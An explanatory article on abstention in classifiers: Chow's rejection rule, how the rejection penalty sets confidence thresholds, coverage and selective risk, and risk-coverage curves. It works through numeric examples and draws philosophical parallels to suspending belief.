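# Choosing the penalty for abstention in classifiers: coverage, error and uncertain costs

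## What does it mean for a classifier to abstain?

A classifier is a program that assigns each case to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it may label an email as spam or not spam, or a scanned digit as one of ten numerals. An ordinary classifier answers every case, however doubtful. A classifier that can abstain has one extra output, meaning "no answer", and a case that gets this output stays undecided or goes to a person or another system. Engineers who built early reading machines called this output a reject, and much of the literature still uses "rejection" to mean abstention.

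Nearly all classifiers that can abstain work from a score. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, give the usual definition, in which one function picks a class and another scores how far to trust the pick. The system abstains when the score falls below a threshold. A popular score is the largest probability that a neural network assigns to any class. An image classifier that puts 0.93 on "cat", 0.05 on "fox" and 0.02 on "dog" would answer "cat" with a confidence of 0.93. If the score really is the probability of being correct, the threshold is the lowest such probability at which the classifier still answers. It is usually written as t below.

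A classifier's confidence score can be read as the probability that its answer is correct only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that its scores match the observed share of correct answers. Of all the cases a calibrated classifier scores at 0.90, for example, about 90% turn out right. Calibration describes groups of cases, so it does not identify which 10% will be wrong. Real scores are often miscalibrated, and a threshold on them then rejects too many or too few cases.

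The standard way to choose t starts from costs. The rejection penalty, d, is the cost of one abstention divided by the cost of one error, with a correct answer costing nothing. At d = 0.10, ten abstentions are as bad as one error. Chow's rule, named after the engineer C. K. Chow, is to answer when the probability of error is below d and to abstain otherwise. Under this rule, for a given classifier and stream of cases, d determines how many cases go unanswered and how many answers are wrong.

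### Coverage, selective risk and overall error

Coverage is the share of all cases that the classifier answers, and the rejection rate is one minus coverage. Selective risk is the error rate among the answered cases only. *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) has both in compact form, using a function s that equals 1 when the system accepts a case X and 0 when it rejects it:

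coverage = P[s(X) = 1]

selective risk = E[loss | s(X) = 1]

For a classifier, the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the second line is the share of answers that are wrong. Because of the condition after the bar, the denominator shrinks as coverage falls. The denominator of the overall error rate includes every case, even the rejected ones, so that rate equals coverage times selective risk.

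The overall error rate is easy to confuse with the selective risk, which is the error rate among only the inputs the classifier accepts. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) describes a commercial machine that read several million bank checks a day. The bank considered a reader economically viable if it handled half of the checks with less than 1% error and passed the rest to human operators, which LeCun and colleagues wrote as 50% correct, 49% reject, 1% error. That 1% is an overall error rate. Of every 100 checks, the machine reads 51 and gets one of them wrong, so the selective risk is close to 2%.

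Researchers now use the same two measures, coverage and risk, to evaluate large language models that decline some questions. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compares the risk of two families of methods only at matched coverage, adjusting one method's threshold until it answers the same share of questions as the other. Without this adjustment, the comparison would tend to favor whichever method answered fewer questions.

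### A worked example with 1,000 cases

Suppose a calibrated classifier receives 1,000 cases, and its confidence takes only five values.

| Confidence | Cases | Wrong if answered | Right if answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 500 | 5 | 495 |
| 0.95 | 200 | 10 | 190 |
| 0.90 | 120 | 12 | 108 |
| 0.80 | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| 0.60 | 80 | 32 | 48 |
| All | 1,000 | 79 | 921 |

The error counts follow from the confidences. Of the 80 cases with confidence 0.60, for example, 40%, or 32, are wrong. In a real sample, the counts would vary around these values. If the classifier answers everything, it makes 79 errors, so selective risk and the overall error rate are both 7.9%.

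The two least confident groups hold 18% of the cases and about two thirds of the errors. Any threshold above 0.80 and no higher than 0.90 rejects those two groups, leaving 82% coverage and 27 errors. Selective risk is then 27/820, or 3.3%, and the overall error rate is 2.7%. The coverage and error rate produced by a single threshold are together called an operating point.

The classifier would have answered 128 of those 180 rejected cases correctly, so it withholds about two and a half correct answers for each error it avoids. A different threshold cannot fix this, because all 80 cases in the last group have the same score. The classifier must accept or reject the 48 right answers and 32 wrong ones together.

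Rabanser and Papernot measure the loss against an oracle that accepts every correct answer before any wrong one. This classifier is right on 92.1% of cases when it answers them all, so the oracle could answer 921 cases without error. At 82% coverage, the oracle would make no errors, while the real system makes 27. The researchers list several reasons why real systems fall short of this harsh standard. One is that some inputs do not determine the answer, so even the best possible rule errs on them. A system can therefore perform well below the oracle even if nothing is wrong with its scores.

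### What an abstention costs

Abstaining has its own costs. *Learning with Rejection* (Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri, 2016) gives the examples of additional medical tests and of transferring a caller from an automated phone system to a customer representative. The paper describes such costs as often more acceptable than those of a wrong prediction, which seems right. A reviewer spends time on the case, a patient waits for a result, and a person who asked a chatbot a question leaves without an answer. If abstaining had no cost, the best policy would be to abstain whenever there was any doubt.

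Mary Elizabeth Stevens estimated the cost of rejects in *Automatic Character Recognition* (1961), a National Bureau of Standards survey of machines that read printed and typed documents. In her example, an office pays ten keypunch operators $4,000 a year each, or $40,000 in total. A reading machine costs $100,000, or $20,000 a year over five years, but the office must also keep enough operators to type in the documents it rejects. If the machine rejects 20% of documents, two operators stay and the yearly cost is $28,000. At 40% the cost is $36,000, and at 50% it is $40,000, the same as without the machine.

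The rejection rate an office could tolerate depended heavily on its size. In Stevens's figures, an office with fifty operators and a $300,000 machine still saves $20,000 a year when the machine rejects 60% of documents. The table has no column for misreadings. Stevens held that in many cases a strict enough threshold could reject every character ambiguous enough to make a misreading likely, leaving only the question of how many rejects the user could afford. This simplification is reasonable for clean print but works poorly for the example above, where even the group at 0.99 contains five errors.

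A classifier that answers all 1,000 cases makes 79 errors, while one that abstains on every case makes none but leaves all the work to the user. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), calls both extremes, and systems close to either, inadequate for practical use. Answering only the 500 cases at 0.99 would cut selective risk to 1%, but the user would still have to handle the other half.

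A low selective risk means little unless coverage is reported with it. *When AI Should Not Decide* (2026), which deals with automated job interviews, recommends reporting both figures and the composition of the deferrals. A hiring system could have the same 82% coverage whether it passed a fair cross-section of applicants to a human interviewer or nearly everyone with a certain accent.

### Ambiguous cases and unfamiliar ones

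There are two quite different reasons to withhold an answer, and the rejection penalty deals well with only one of them.

A case is ambiguous when the classifier cannot recover the right answer from the information it has. For example, a hurried handwritten numeral may be a 4 or a 9, and two patients with different diseases may have identical records. More training data does not help, because the records lack whatever would tell the patients apart. Hendrickx and colleagues also count errors as ambiguity when the model is too simple for its task, such as when it can only draw a straight boundary between classes whose true boundary is curved. More data will not fix these errors either, but a more flexible model might.

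The other reason to abstain is novelty, meaning that the case is unlike anything in the training data. A sensor may have broken, the population may have drifted since training, or someone may have built the input to mislead the system. These cases are awkward because the classifier's confidence can stay high. For example, a classifier of handwritten digits that receives the letter B has to divide its probability among the ten digits, and it may well put 0.97 on 8.

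The kind of rejection a system can perform depends on what its model has learned. Logistic regression and standard neural networks estimate the probability of each class given the input. Hendrickx and colleagues describe them as suited to ambiguity rejection but unable to detect novelty, because they do not model how usual the input itself is. Outlier detectors can identify inputs from regions with little training data, but they do not model where the classes overlap. A model of the full joint distribution of inputs and classes could in principle support both kinds of rejection, but it is hard to estimate when there are many features. In practice, designers often place a novelty detector with its own threshold in front of the classifier as a filter.

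Chow's rule compares d with a probability of error, so it is only as good as that probability. A calibrated classifier gives a sound probability for ambiguous cases, but the 0.03 it gives for the letter B is baseless, and it would still answer "8" if the penalty were lowered from 0.10 to 0.05. The penalties can be the same for both kinds of case, and the same comparison would apply to a novel case if its true chance of error were known, but that number is hard to get. The 1,000 cases of the worked example are all of a familiar kind because nobody could expect calibrated scores on unfamiliar ones.

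### Origins in character recognition

The method comes from office automation. Chow wrote *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (1957) as an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, when companies wanted machines to read checks and other business documents. In one design, a magnetic head passed over a character printed in magnetic ink and produced an electrical signal. The machine compared this signal with a stored pattern for each possible character and chose the best match. This would never fail with perfect printing and noiseless equipment, but when the print was worn, two patterns could match the signal almost equally well.

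Chow mentioned the option of rejecting a character whenever the second-highest score exceeded some fixed fraction of the highest, but pointed out that nothing guaranteed this to be the best rule. The text that Agrawala (1977) reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns* sets out an alternative, which treats each reading as a decision under uncertainty and gives every outcome a weight for the loss it causes. Misreading a character had to weigh more than rejecting it, and rejecting it more than reading it correctly. The weight on a misreading was usually much the largest, since Chow considered undetected errors the most serious concern in designing such a machine. An operator can deal with a rejected character right away, while a misread amount goes unnoticed until somebody checks it.

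The weights could also differ between mistakes, since taking a four for an asterisk might do less harm than taking it for a nine. Given the weights, the best machine chooses the decision with the smallest expected loss for each character, including rejection. Chow assumed that the statistics of the signals and the noise were known, so ambiguity was the only reason to reject. Chow also derived the system that makes the fewest errors at a given rejection rate, for users who would rather not assign weights to errors.

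In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) returned to the problem with a simpler cost structure, with one cost for every error and another for every reject, and worked out how the error rate falls as the rejection rate rises. Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri credit Chow with the first study of this trade-off. Under the best rule, the early rejections remove the most errors and later ones remove progressively fewer. In the worked example, rejecting the 80 cases at 0.60 removes 32 errors, or two for every five cases rejected, while also rejecting the 120 cases at 0.90 would remove only one for every ten.

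## How does the penalty for abstaining set the confidence threshold?

For each case, Chow's rule compares the penalty for abstaining with the expected loss from answering. The confidence threshold is the point where the two are equal, and above it abstaining is the worse choice.

### Deriving the threshold

Let C_c be the cost of a correct answer, C_r the cost of an abstention and C_e the cost of an error, with C_c the smallest and C_e the largest. Take a case on which the classifier's best answer has probability p of being correct. If the classifier answers, it incurs C_c with probability p and C_e with probability 1 − p. If it abstains, it incurs C_r for certain. Answering is therefore worthwhile when

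p × C_c + (1 − p) × C_e ≤ C_r

Collecting the terms in p gives C_e − C_r ≤ p × (C_e − C_c). An error costs more than a correct answer, so the bracket is positive, and dividing by it gives

p ≥ (C_e − C_r) / (C_e − C_c)

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold, t. Suppose an insurer's classifier costs $1 per claim when it is right, $21 when it is wrong, and $4 when it passes the claim to a clerk. Then t is (21 − 4)/(21 − 1), or 0.85.

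Only a ratio of differences matters here. Doubling all three costs, or adding $10 to each, leaves t at 0.85. The insurer can therefore rescale the costs so that a correct answer costs 0 and an error costs 1. On that scale an abstention costs

d = (C_r − C_c) / (C_e − C_c)

which is 3/20, or 0.15, and the threshold becomes t = 1 − d. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) relates Chow's threshold to this same ratio. It is easy to get wrong in practice. Dividing $4 by $21 gives 0.19, because it ignores the dollar that even a correct answer costs.

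Applying the rule to every case also gives the lowest expected total cost, since the total is the sum over cases. This assumes that the cost of rejecting one case does not depend on how many others the classifier rejects. That fails if, for example, the insurer has only two clerks. The rule also needs the true value of p, and *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* points out that nobody has exact probabilities in practice.

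The option to abstain does not change which class the classifier should choose when it does answer. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) describe the best strategy as using the ordinary classifier with the lowest expected loss, answering when its expected loss on a case is below the penalty for abstaining, and abstaining when it is above. When the two are equal, either choice is optimal. Such ties can involve a whole group of cases. In the example of 1,000 cases, with d = 0.10, answering the 120 cases with confidence 0.90 produces 12 errors, and abstaining on them adds a penalty of 120 × 0.10, which is also 12.

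The rule does not require the exact value of p either, only which side of the threshold it falls on. At d = 0.20, a classifier that is 88% sure and one that is 96% sure should both answer. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2021) based a method on this in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*. For two classes, they train one classifier to decide whether the probability of the positive class exceeds 1 − d and another to decide whether it exceeds d. The system answers "positive" if the probability exceeds 1 − d, answers "negative" if it does not exceed d, and abstains otherwise. This avoids estimating the probability itself, which is hard to do well with deep neural networks.

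### The rule applied to the 1,000 cases

We can apply the insurer's penalty of 0.15 to the worked example. Costs are measured in errors, so one error counts as 1 and one abstention as 0.15.

| Confidence | Cases | Cost of answering | Cost of abstaining | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 500 | 5 | 75 | answer |
| 0.95 | 200 | 10 | 30 | answer |
| 0.90 | 120 | 12 | 18 | answer |
| 0.80 | 100 | 20 | 15 | abstain |
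| 0.60 | 80 | 32 | 12 | abstain |

The classifier answers the top three groups, which contain 27 errors, and abstains on the other 180 cases. At a penalty of 0.15 each, the abstentions add another 27, for a total loss of 54. Answering every case would give a loss of 79.

Moving the threshold one group in either direction from the best policy raises the cost by about a tenth. Rejecting only the 80 least confident cases leaves 47 errors and costs 59 in total, while rejecting the lowest three groups leaves 15 errors and costs 60. Rejecting the group at 0.60 accounts for 20 of the 25 error-units that the best policy saves over answering everything, so a designer who rejected that group but mistakenly answered the next would still get most of the benefit.

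### When abstaining never pays

With K classes, abstaining can lower the expected cost of a case only if the penalty d is below 1 − 1/K. The most probable class always has a probability of at least 1/K, so the chance that it is wrong is never more than 1 − 1/K. Schuster (2024), in *Abstaining Machine Learning*, gives the same limit and explains it as the requirement that abstaining have a lower expected cost than a random guess. The limit is 0.9 for a classifier of the ten digits and 0.5 for a two-class classifier.

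A particular classifier can stop abstaining well before that. In the worked example, the lowest confidence is 0.60, so no case has an error probability above 0.40, and the classifier should answer all 1,000 cases at any penalty above 0.40.

Charoenphakdee and colleagues consider only penalties below 0.5, whatever the number of classes. With a penalty above 0.5, a classifier with ten classes would sometimes give an answer that is more likely wrong than right. That could be sensible for a program that suggests tags for holiday photos, but it does not suit the applications they have in mind, such as medical diagnosis and product inspection.

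Corani and Antonucci (2012), in *Credal Classification based on AODE and compression coefficients*, illustrate the two-class limit with two imaginary doctors. One diagnoses every patient as healthy or diseased at random. The other always names both possibilities, which amounts to abstaining. A hospital earns 1 for a correct diagnosis, 0 for a wrong one and 1/2 when a doctor names both, so the two doctors earn it the same amount on average. But the income from the guessing doctor varies, so a cautious manager would prefer the doctor who abstains.

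To reflect this preference, Corani and Antonucci use a scoring scheme from earlier work by Zaffalon and colleagues, in which naming both classes scores between 0.65 and 0.80 instead of 0.50. If a correct answer scores 1 and an error 0, the rejection penalty d is one minus the score for naming both classes, so d is between 0.20 and 0.35. An organization that dislikes unpredictable losses can therefore keep Chow's rule and lower d.

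### When one kind of error costs more

So far every error has cost the same. In medical screening a missed disease usually does far more harm than a false alarm, and a single confidence threshold then no longer gives the lowest cost. Let a be the cost of a false negative, b the cost of a false positive and r the cost of abstaining, with correct answers costing nothing. If the probability of the positive class is q, the three options have these expected costs:

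answer "negative": q × a

answer "positive": (1 − q) × b

abstain: r

Abstaining is cheaper than answering "negative" when q is above r/a, and cheaper than answering "positive" when q is below 1 − r/b. The classifier should therefore abstain when

r/a < q < 1 − r/b

This zone exists only if r/a + r/b < 1, or equivalently r < ab/(a + b). Hu (2011), in *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?*, gives both thresholds and the bound, and credits Pietraszek with an earlier derivation. When both errors cost 1, the zone runs from d to 1 − d and vanishes at d = 0.5, as before.

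For example, suppose the penalty is 10 for a missed disease, 2 for a false alarm and 1 for a referral to a specialist. The classifier should then refer patients whose probability of disease is between 0.10 and 0.50. It should refer a patient at 0.12, although "negative" would be right 88% of the time, and answer "positive" for a patient at 0.55, although that would be wrong 45% of the time. The classifier therefore needs 90% confidence to answer "negative" but only 50% to answer "positive".

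As referrals become more expensive, the zone narrows from both sides. It closes when a referral costs 20/12 (about 1.67), where both limits equal 1/6. That is also the probability at which a classifier that cannot abstain should switch from "negative" to "positive".

Hu's general version lets the cost of abstaining depend on the true class as well. If abstaining costs r_P on a positive case and r_N on a negative one, the lower limit becomes r_N / (r_N + a − r_P) and the upper limit becomes (b − r_N) / (b − r_N + r_P). Suppose waiting for a specialist harms sick patients, so that a referral costs 3 for them and 1 for everyone else. The abstention zone shrinks from 0.10–0.50 to 0.125–0.25, mostly because raising an alarm immediately now has a lower expected cost than making a patient who may be sick wait.

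The extra detail has a drawback: different sets of costs can produce the same decisions, which Hu calls parameter redundancy. For example, costs of 11 for a missed disease, 3 for a false alarm, 2 for referring a sick patient and 1 for referring a healthy one give thresholds of 0.10 and 0.50, as the simpler costs above do. Someone who knows only the two thresholds cannot tell which costs the designer chose. This problem does not arise with a single error cost, because d is always 1 − t.

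### Three ways to write the same rule

People state the rule as a rejection penalty d, as a confidence threshold t, or as an error penalty L. The last form comes from scoring. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. Answering with probability p of being correct then has an expected score of p − (1 − p) × L, which is at least zero when

p ≥ L / (1 + L)

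So t = L/(1 + L), and in the other direction L = t/(1 − t) = (1 − d)/d.

| Rejection penalty d | Threshold t | Error penalty L |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 3 |
| 0.15 | 0.85 | 5.67 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 9 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 19 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 99 |

When L = 3, d is 1/4, because an abstention forgoes 1 point relative to a correct answer and an error forgoes 4. A common mistake is to read L = 3 as "an error is three times as bad as an abstention" and set d to 1/3, though this matters less as L grows. When the threshold is already high, a small increase implies a much larger penalty for errors, so raising it from 0.95 to 0.99 makes sense only if the penalty is about five times as large.

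Exams with negative marking use the error penalty. On a multiple-choice test with five options, a typical scheme deducts a quarter of a point for a wrong answer. That gives a threshold of 0.20, the chance of guessing right. A student who knows nothing neither gains nor loses on average by guessing, and a student who can rule out even one option should answer. In general, deducting 1/(K − 1) points on a question with K options corresponds to d = 1 − 1/K, the penalty at which abstaining stops being useful. Such a scheme does not discourage poorly supported answers. An examiner who wanted students to answer only when at least 75% sure would have to deduct three points. Researchers also put penalties of this kind into the instructions they give language models.

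### The same threshold for belief

Philosophers have also derived this formula to work out when a person should believe something. In *The Will To Believe* (1897), James separated the duty to know the truth from the duty to avoid error. Someone who cared only about avoiding error could believe nothing at all. James compared this attitude to a general keeping soldiers out of battle forever to avoid risking a single wound.

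Easwaran (2015), in *Dr. Truthlove*, put numbers on the two duties. A true belief earns R, a false one loses W, and a claim that the person does not believe counts for nothing. If the claim has probability P, believing it has an expected score of R × P − W × (1 − P). This is positive when

P > W / (R + W)

Setting R to 1 and W to L turns this into the exam formula, with suspended judgment in place of a blank answer. If R were larger than W, a person would do better to believe both a claim and its negation than to believe neither, since the pair would always earn R − W. Easwaran found this strange and so required that R be no larger than W, which for a classifier corresponds to the two-class limit of d at most 0.5. The blog post *How inaccurate is your total doxastic state?* (2014) works through an example with R = 0.4 and W = 0.6. With these values, a person believes a claim at a probability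 of 0.6 or more, disbelieves it at 0.4 or less and suspends judgment in between, as a two-class classifier would with d = 0.4.

Dorst, in *Lockeans Maximize Expected Accuracy*, reaches the same threshold and credits Easwaran with proving it first, but interprets it differently. Easwaran treats beliefs as the real mental states and probabilities as only a convenient way to summarize them, whereas Dorst thinks belief may be nothing more than high enough confidence. Dorst also lets the threshold vary with the question. Suppose Steve holds 480 of 1,000 lottery tickets and 520 other people hold one each. If someone asks who will win, it is natural to say "I think Steve will", even though his probability of winning is only 0.48. In Dorst's account, a question that calls for a best guess lowers the penalty for being wrong.

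Earlier philosophers, including Hempel, Levi and Maher, also asked what to believe given how good it is to be right and how bad it is to be wrong. According to Dorst, they missed the threshold rule only because they added requirements from outside, such as that a person believe everything that follows logically from their beliefs. The worked example shows why that requirement conflicts with a threshold. The classifier answers all 500 cases at 0.99 confidence, and anyone who believed each answer would also have to believe that all 500 are right. If the errors are independent, the chance of that is less than 1%. Chow's rule avoids the conflict because it applies to each answer separately and allows about five errors in exchange for 495 correct answers.

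Many philosophers reject the idea that high probability is enough for belief. They argue that someone with one of 1,000 lottery tickets should believe only that the ticket will probably lose, not that it will lose. Dorst replies that people say "I think it will lose" without hesitation. The objection matters less for classifiers. A bank has to either pay a check or send it to an operator, and the costs of that decision do not depend on whether anyone believes the amount.

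### Which abstaining systems suspend judgment?

Schuster argues that whether an abstaining classifier resembles a person who suspends judgment depends on how it produces its abstentions. In what Schuster calls an attached system, the part that rejects is separate from the part that predicts. The simplest version is an ordinary classifier with a fixed confidence threshold. In a merged system, abstention is one more output that the classifier learns along with the others. Designers can train a merged system by labeling some examples "abstain", or by keeping the labels and changing the training loss to, say, 1 for an error, 0 for a correct answer and 0.2 for an abstention.

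Schuster concludes that only merged systems resemble suspended judgment. A person who suspends judgment on whether a tumor is malignant is responding to that question. In an attached system with a threshold, the classifier has already answered "malignant" or "benign", and the threshold then settles a different question, whether the answer is certain enough. Among merged systems, training on examples labeled "abstain" makes abstention just another class. Systems that learn from the changed loss come closest to suspended judgment, because abstaining in them means that the question has an answer the evidence does not yet reveal.

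Schuster argues that applying a confidence threshold is different from a person reflecting on how much they know, although the two look similar. Such reflection has to start from indecision, but an attached system has already picked a class before the threshold is applied. Schuster also doubts that thresholding counts as a system assessing its own evidence, because the predictor and the rejector may be better understood as two systems.

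Merged and attached systems work differently, but with exact probabilities and the same penalty, the ideal versions of both abstain on the same cases. Schuster uses Chow's rule to explain when a merged system should abstain. Chow's original character reader is hard to classify as either type. It treats rejection as one of the possible answers and chooses the answer with the smallest expected loss, as a merged system does, but it has not learned when to reject.

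Dorst's account of belief also does not distinguish suspending judgment from merely lacking a belief. It gives both the same score, on the grounds that if one scored higher, nobody would have reason to choose the other. Schuster instead draws on philosophers who regard suspension as a more demanding state, in which a person recognizes that they cannot yet tell. Whether a classifier with a threshold suspends judgment therefore depends on which account is right, which cannot be determined from the costs used to set d.

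## How does one penalty determine the share of cases rejected?

The penalty d sets the confidence threshold at t = 1 − d, but the share of cases that fall below it depends on how hard they are. The classifier rejects few cases if most are easy, but with the same penalty it may reject half of a harder batch.

A classifier's accuracy alone is not enough to predict its rejection rate. For example, suppose d = 0.15 and a calibrated classifier would make about 79 errors on each of two streams of 1,000 cases if it answered everything, as in the worked example. In the first stream, 50 cases have a confidence of 0.5 and the other 950 have a confidence of 0.943, so the classifier rejects 5% and makes 54 errors. In the second, 500 cases have a confidence of 0.842 and the classifier is certain of the rest, so it rejects 50% and makes no errors.

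What matters is the distribution of confidence. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, wrote both rates as integrals over it. Let w be the confidence on a case and f(w) its density, meaning how common each level of confidence is. Then

rejection rate = ∫ f(w) dw, over all w below t

overall error rate = ∫ (1 − w) f(w) dw, over all w from t to 1

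The factor 1 − w is the chance that an answer with confidence w is wrong.

Hellman and Raviv also derived an upper limit on the rejection rate. Every rejected case has an error probability of at least d, so rejecting a share R of the cases removes at least d × R from the overall error rate. Abstention cannot remove more errors than the classifier would have made, so R is at most the error rate without abstention divided by d. In the worked example at d = 0.15, that limit is 7.9/15, or 53%, while the actual rate is 18%. A usable figure requires data. Dalitz (2009), in *Reject Options and Confidence Measures for kNN Classifiers*, likewise notes that the threshold directly limits the error rate but has no simple relation to the rejection rate.

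The rejection rate can also change when the inputs get worse. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, Ortiz (2026) tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 300 multiple-choice questions about videos, which the model saw as still frames. At a threshold of 0.71, the system answered 63.7% of the questions with 15 to 18 frames per video and 53.7% with six, while the selective risk stayed at about 9%. Ortiz considers this drop in coverage too small given that two thirds of the frames were removed. But the error rate at a threshold of zero rose only from 23.6% to 27.4%, so many of the questions evidently did not need the extra frames.

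### Sweeping the penalty through the 1,000 cases

In the worked example, confidence takes only five values, so lowering d from 0.50 toward zero produces only a few different results.

| Penalty d | Threshold t | Coverage | Errors | Selective risk | Same result for d between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 100% | 79 | 7.9% | 0.40 and 1 |
| 0.30 | 0.70 | 92% | 47 | 5.1% | 0.20 and 0.40 |
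| 0.15 | 0.85 | 82% | 27 | 3.3% | 0.10 and 0.20 |
| 0.07 | 0.93 | 70% | 15 | 2.1% | 0.05 and 0.10 |
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 50% | 5 | 1.0% | 0.01 and 0.05 |

Lowering d from 0.39 to 0.21 almost halves the penalty but doesn't change which cases the classifier rejects. Lowering it further to 0.19 sends another 100 cases to a reviewer. When d is below 0.01, the classifier rejects every case, so an organization that considers an error more than 100 times as bad as an abstention should not use it.

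Coverage jumps at these boundaries but the total loss does not, because at d = 0.20 answering the 100 cases with confidence 0.80 adds the same loss as rejecting them. Setting d to 0.19 when the true value is 0.21 therefore adds the equivalent of only one error per 1,000 cases, but it sends the reviewers 180 cases instead of 80. A small mistake in d does little harm as long as the reviewers have time for the extra cases.

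A designer can reach the coverages in between by rejecting tied cases at random. Answering half of the cases at 0.80 would give 87% coverage and about 37 errors. Random rejection never lowers the expected cost, but it can help when reviewers have a fixed capacity.

### Chow's slope relation

Suppose the threshold rises slightly, so that the classifier rejects a few more cases. Those cases were just above the threshold, so each had an error probability very close to d. Rejecting them therefore removes about d errors per case:

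change in overall error rate = −d × change in rejection rate

The two integrals give the same result. Raising t by a small amount dt adds f(t) dt to the rejection rate and subtracts (1 − t) f(t) dt from the error rate. The change in error divided by the change in rejection is therefore −(1 − t), or −d. The density f(t) cancels, so the relation holds for any stream of cases, however many of them the classifier rejects.

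The penalty d is therefore the error rate of the last cases admitted, while selective risk is the average error rate over all answered cases. People easily confuse the two. For example, a manager who will accept errors in up to 10% of answers might set d to 0.10. The classifier in the worked example meets that limit even when it answers every case, but at d = 0.10 it would reject at least 180 of them, so a target for the error rate needs a different procedure.

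Chow showed in 1970 that the error rate can be calculated from the rejection rate alone, if that rate is known for every penalty up to d. When the penalty rises slightly, each abstention costs slightly more, so the total cost per case grows by the rejection rate times the increase. Any cases that switch from abstention to an answer add nothing, because both options cost the same at the point of switching. The total cost at d is therefore the area under a graph of the rejection rate against the penalty, from zero to d.

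For the worked example at d = 0.15, the rejection rate is 100% up to a penalty of 0.01, 50% up to 0.05, 30% up to 0.10 and 18% from there to 0.15. The area under this curve is 0.010 + 0.020 + 0.015 + 0.009 = 0.054, which is the total loss of 54 per 1,000 cases found earlier. Abstentions account for 0.18 × 0.15, or 27 per 1,000, which leaves 27 errors per 1,000 cases. An operator can count rejections without knowing the right answers, and so could estimate a well-calibrated classifier's error rate from unlabeled cases.

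Combes and Ferrie (2015), in *Cost of postselection in decision theory*, apply the same relation to a physicist who must say which of two quantum states a source has produced, or decline to say. The states overlap, so no measurement can always tell them apart. For one pair of states and a penalty of 0.3, the best strategy declines 72% of the time and is wrong 4.3% of the time. In the worked example, the same penalty leads to only 8% of cases being rejected. If the penalty is above about 0.40, the best strategy for this pair is never to decline. The physicist can also choose a different measurement for each penalty, so here the penalty affects the distribution of confidence as well as the threshold.

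### Two overlapping normal classes

With a continuous score the jumps disappear. Suppose each case has a single measurement x, which follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The distribution is centered at +1 for positive cases and at −1 for negative ones, and the classes are equally common. The odds that a case is positive are then e^(2x) to 1. The classifier answers "positive" when x is above zero and "negative" when it is below, and its confidence is at least 1 − d when e raised to the power 2|x| is at least (1 − d)/d. It should therefore reject a case when

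|x| < ½ × ln((1 − d)/d)

| Penalty d | Rejected range of x | Rejected | Overall error rate | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | none | 0% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 0.20 | −0.69 to 0.69 | 33.4% | 4.5% | 6.8% |
| 0.10 | −1.10 to 1.10 | 52.1% | 1.8% | 3.7% |

Lowering the penalty d from 0.50 to 0.20 removes 11.3 points of error and adds 33.4 points of rejection, an average of 0.34 errors removed per additional rejected case. Lowering d further to 0.10 removes only 0.15 errors per additional rejected case. Each average lies between the penalties at the two ends of its step, as the slope relation implies.

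The rejection rate depends strongly on how far apart the classes are. If their centers move out to +2 and −2, the classifier rejects 6.8% of cases at a penalty of 0.10, down from 52.1%, and its overall error rate is 0.5%.

### Drawing and reading a risk-coverage curve

A risk-coverage curve shows a classifier's selective risk and coverage at every threshold. To draw one, we sort a test set with known answers by confidence, highest first, and after each case plot the selective risk of the cases so far against their share of the whole set. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) notes that coverage moves in steps of 1/N for a set of N cases if no two have the same confidence. Tied cases have to enter together, so the curve for the worked example has only five points, one for each row of its table.

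The right-hand end of the curve is the error rate when the classifier answers every case. If the curve falls steeply from there as coverage shrinks, the errors are concentrated among the cases with low scores. A flat curve means the score does not help to tell wrong answers from right ones.

The left-hand end of the curve can be erratic because it rests on few cases. If the most confident answer is wrong, selective risk starts at 100% and is still 1% after 100 cases, even if the next 99 are right. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) shows this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. One method made 446 errors, and the four most confident caused the first four peaks in its curve, up to about 27% coverage. The photographs behind such confident errors were often ambiguous or mislabelled. Ortiz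 leaves out any threshold at which fewer than 50 answers remain, which seems sensible.

Traub and colleagues prefer to plot the overall error rate, which they call generalized risk, against coverage, so that a single confident error barely affects the curve. This curve is also better for choosing a threshold, because its slope at each point is d. The best operating point for a given penalty is where a line of slope d, moved up from below, first touches the curve. The slope of the ordinary curve is harder to use, since it equals d minus the selective risk, all divided by coverage. Some researchers reduce a curve to the area under it, which amounts to averaging over many possible costs.

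Sometimes one operating point is better than another whatever the penalty. Condessa, Bioucas-Dias and Kovačević (2015), in *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection*, identify three such situations. If two operating points reject equally many cases, the one with more correct answers is better. If they give equally many correct answers, the one that rejects more is better, because it makes fewer errors. If they make equally many errors, the one that rejects less is better.

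Otherwise the choice depends on d. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* gives an example of two language models, one answering 5% of questions with 99% accuracy and the other answering 80% with 90% accuracy. Of all questions, the first answers 0.05% wrongly and the second 8%. The second model makes 7.95 more errors per 100 questions and abstains 75 fewer times, so it has the lower cost whenever d is above 7.95/75, or about 0.11.

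### Finding the optimum on an ROC curve

For two classes with unequal error costs, a designer can find both thresholds on a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Its horizontal axis is the false positive rate, the share of negative cases that the classifier labels positive. Its vertical axis is the true positive rate, the share of positive cases that it labels positive. Lowering the score needed for a positive label moves the classifier up and to the right along the curve.

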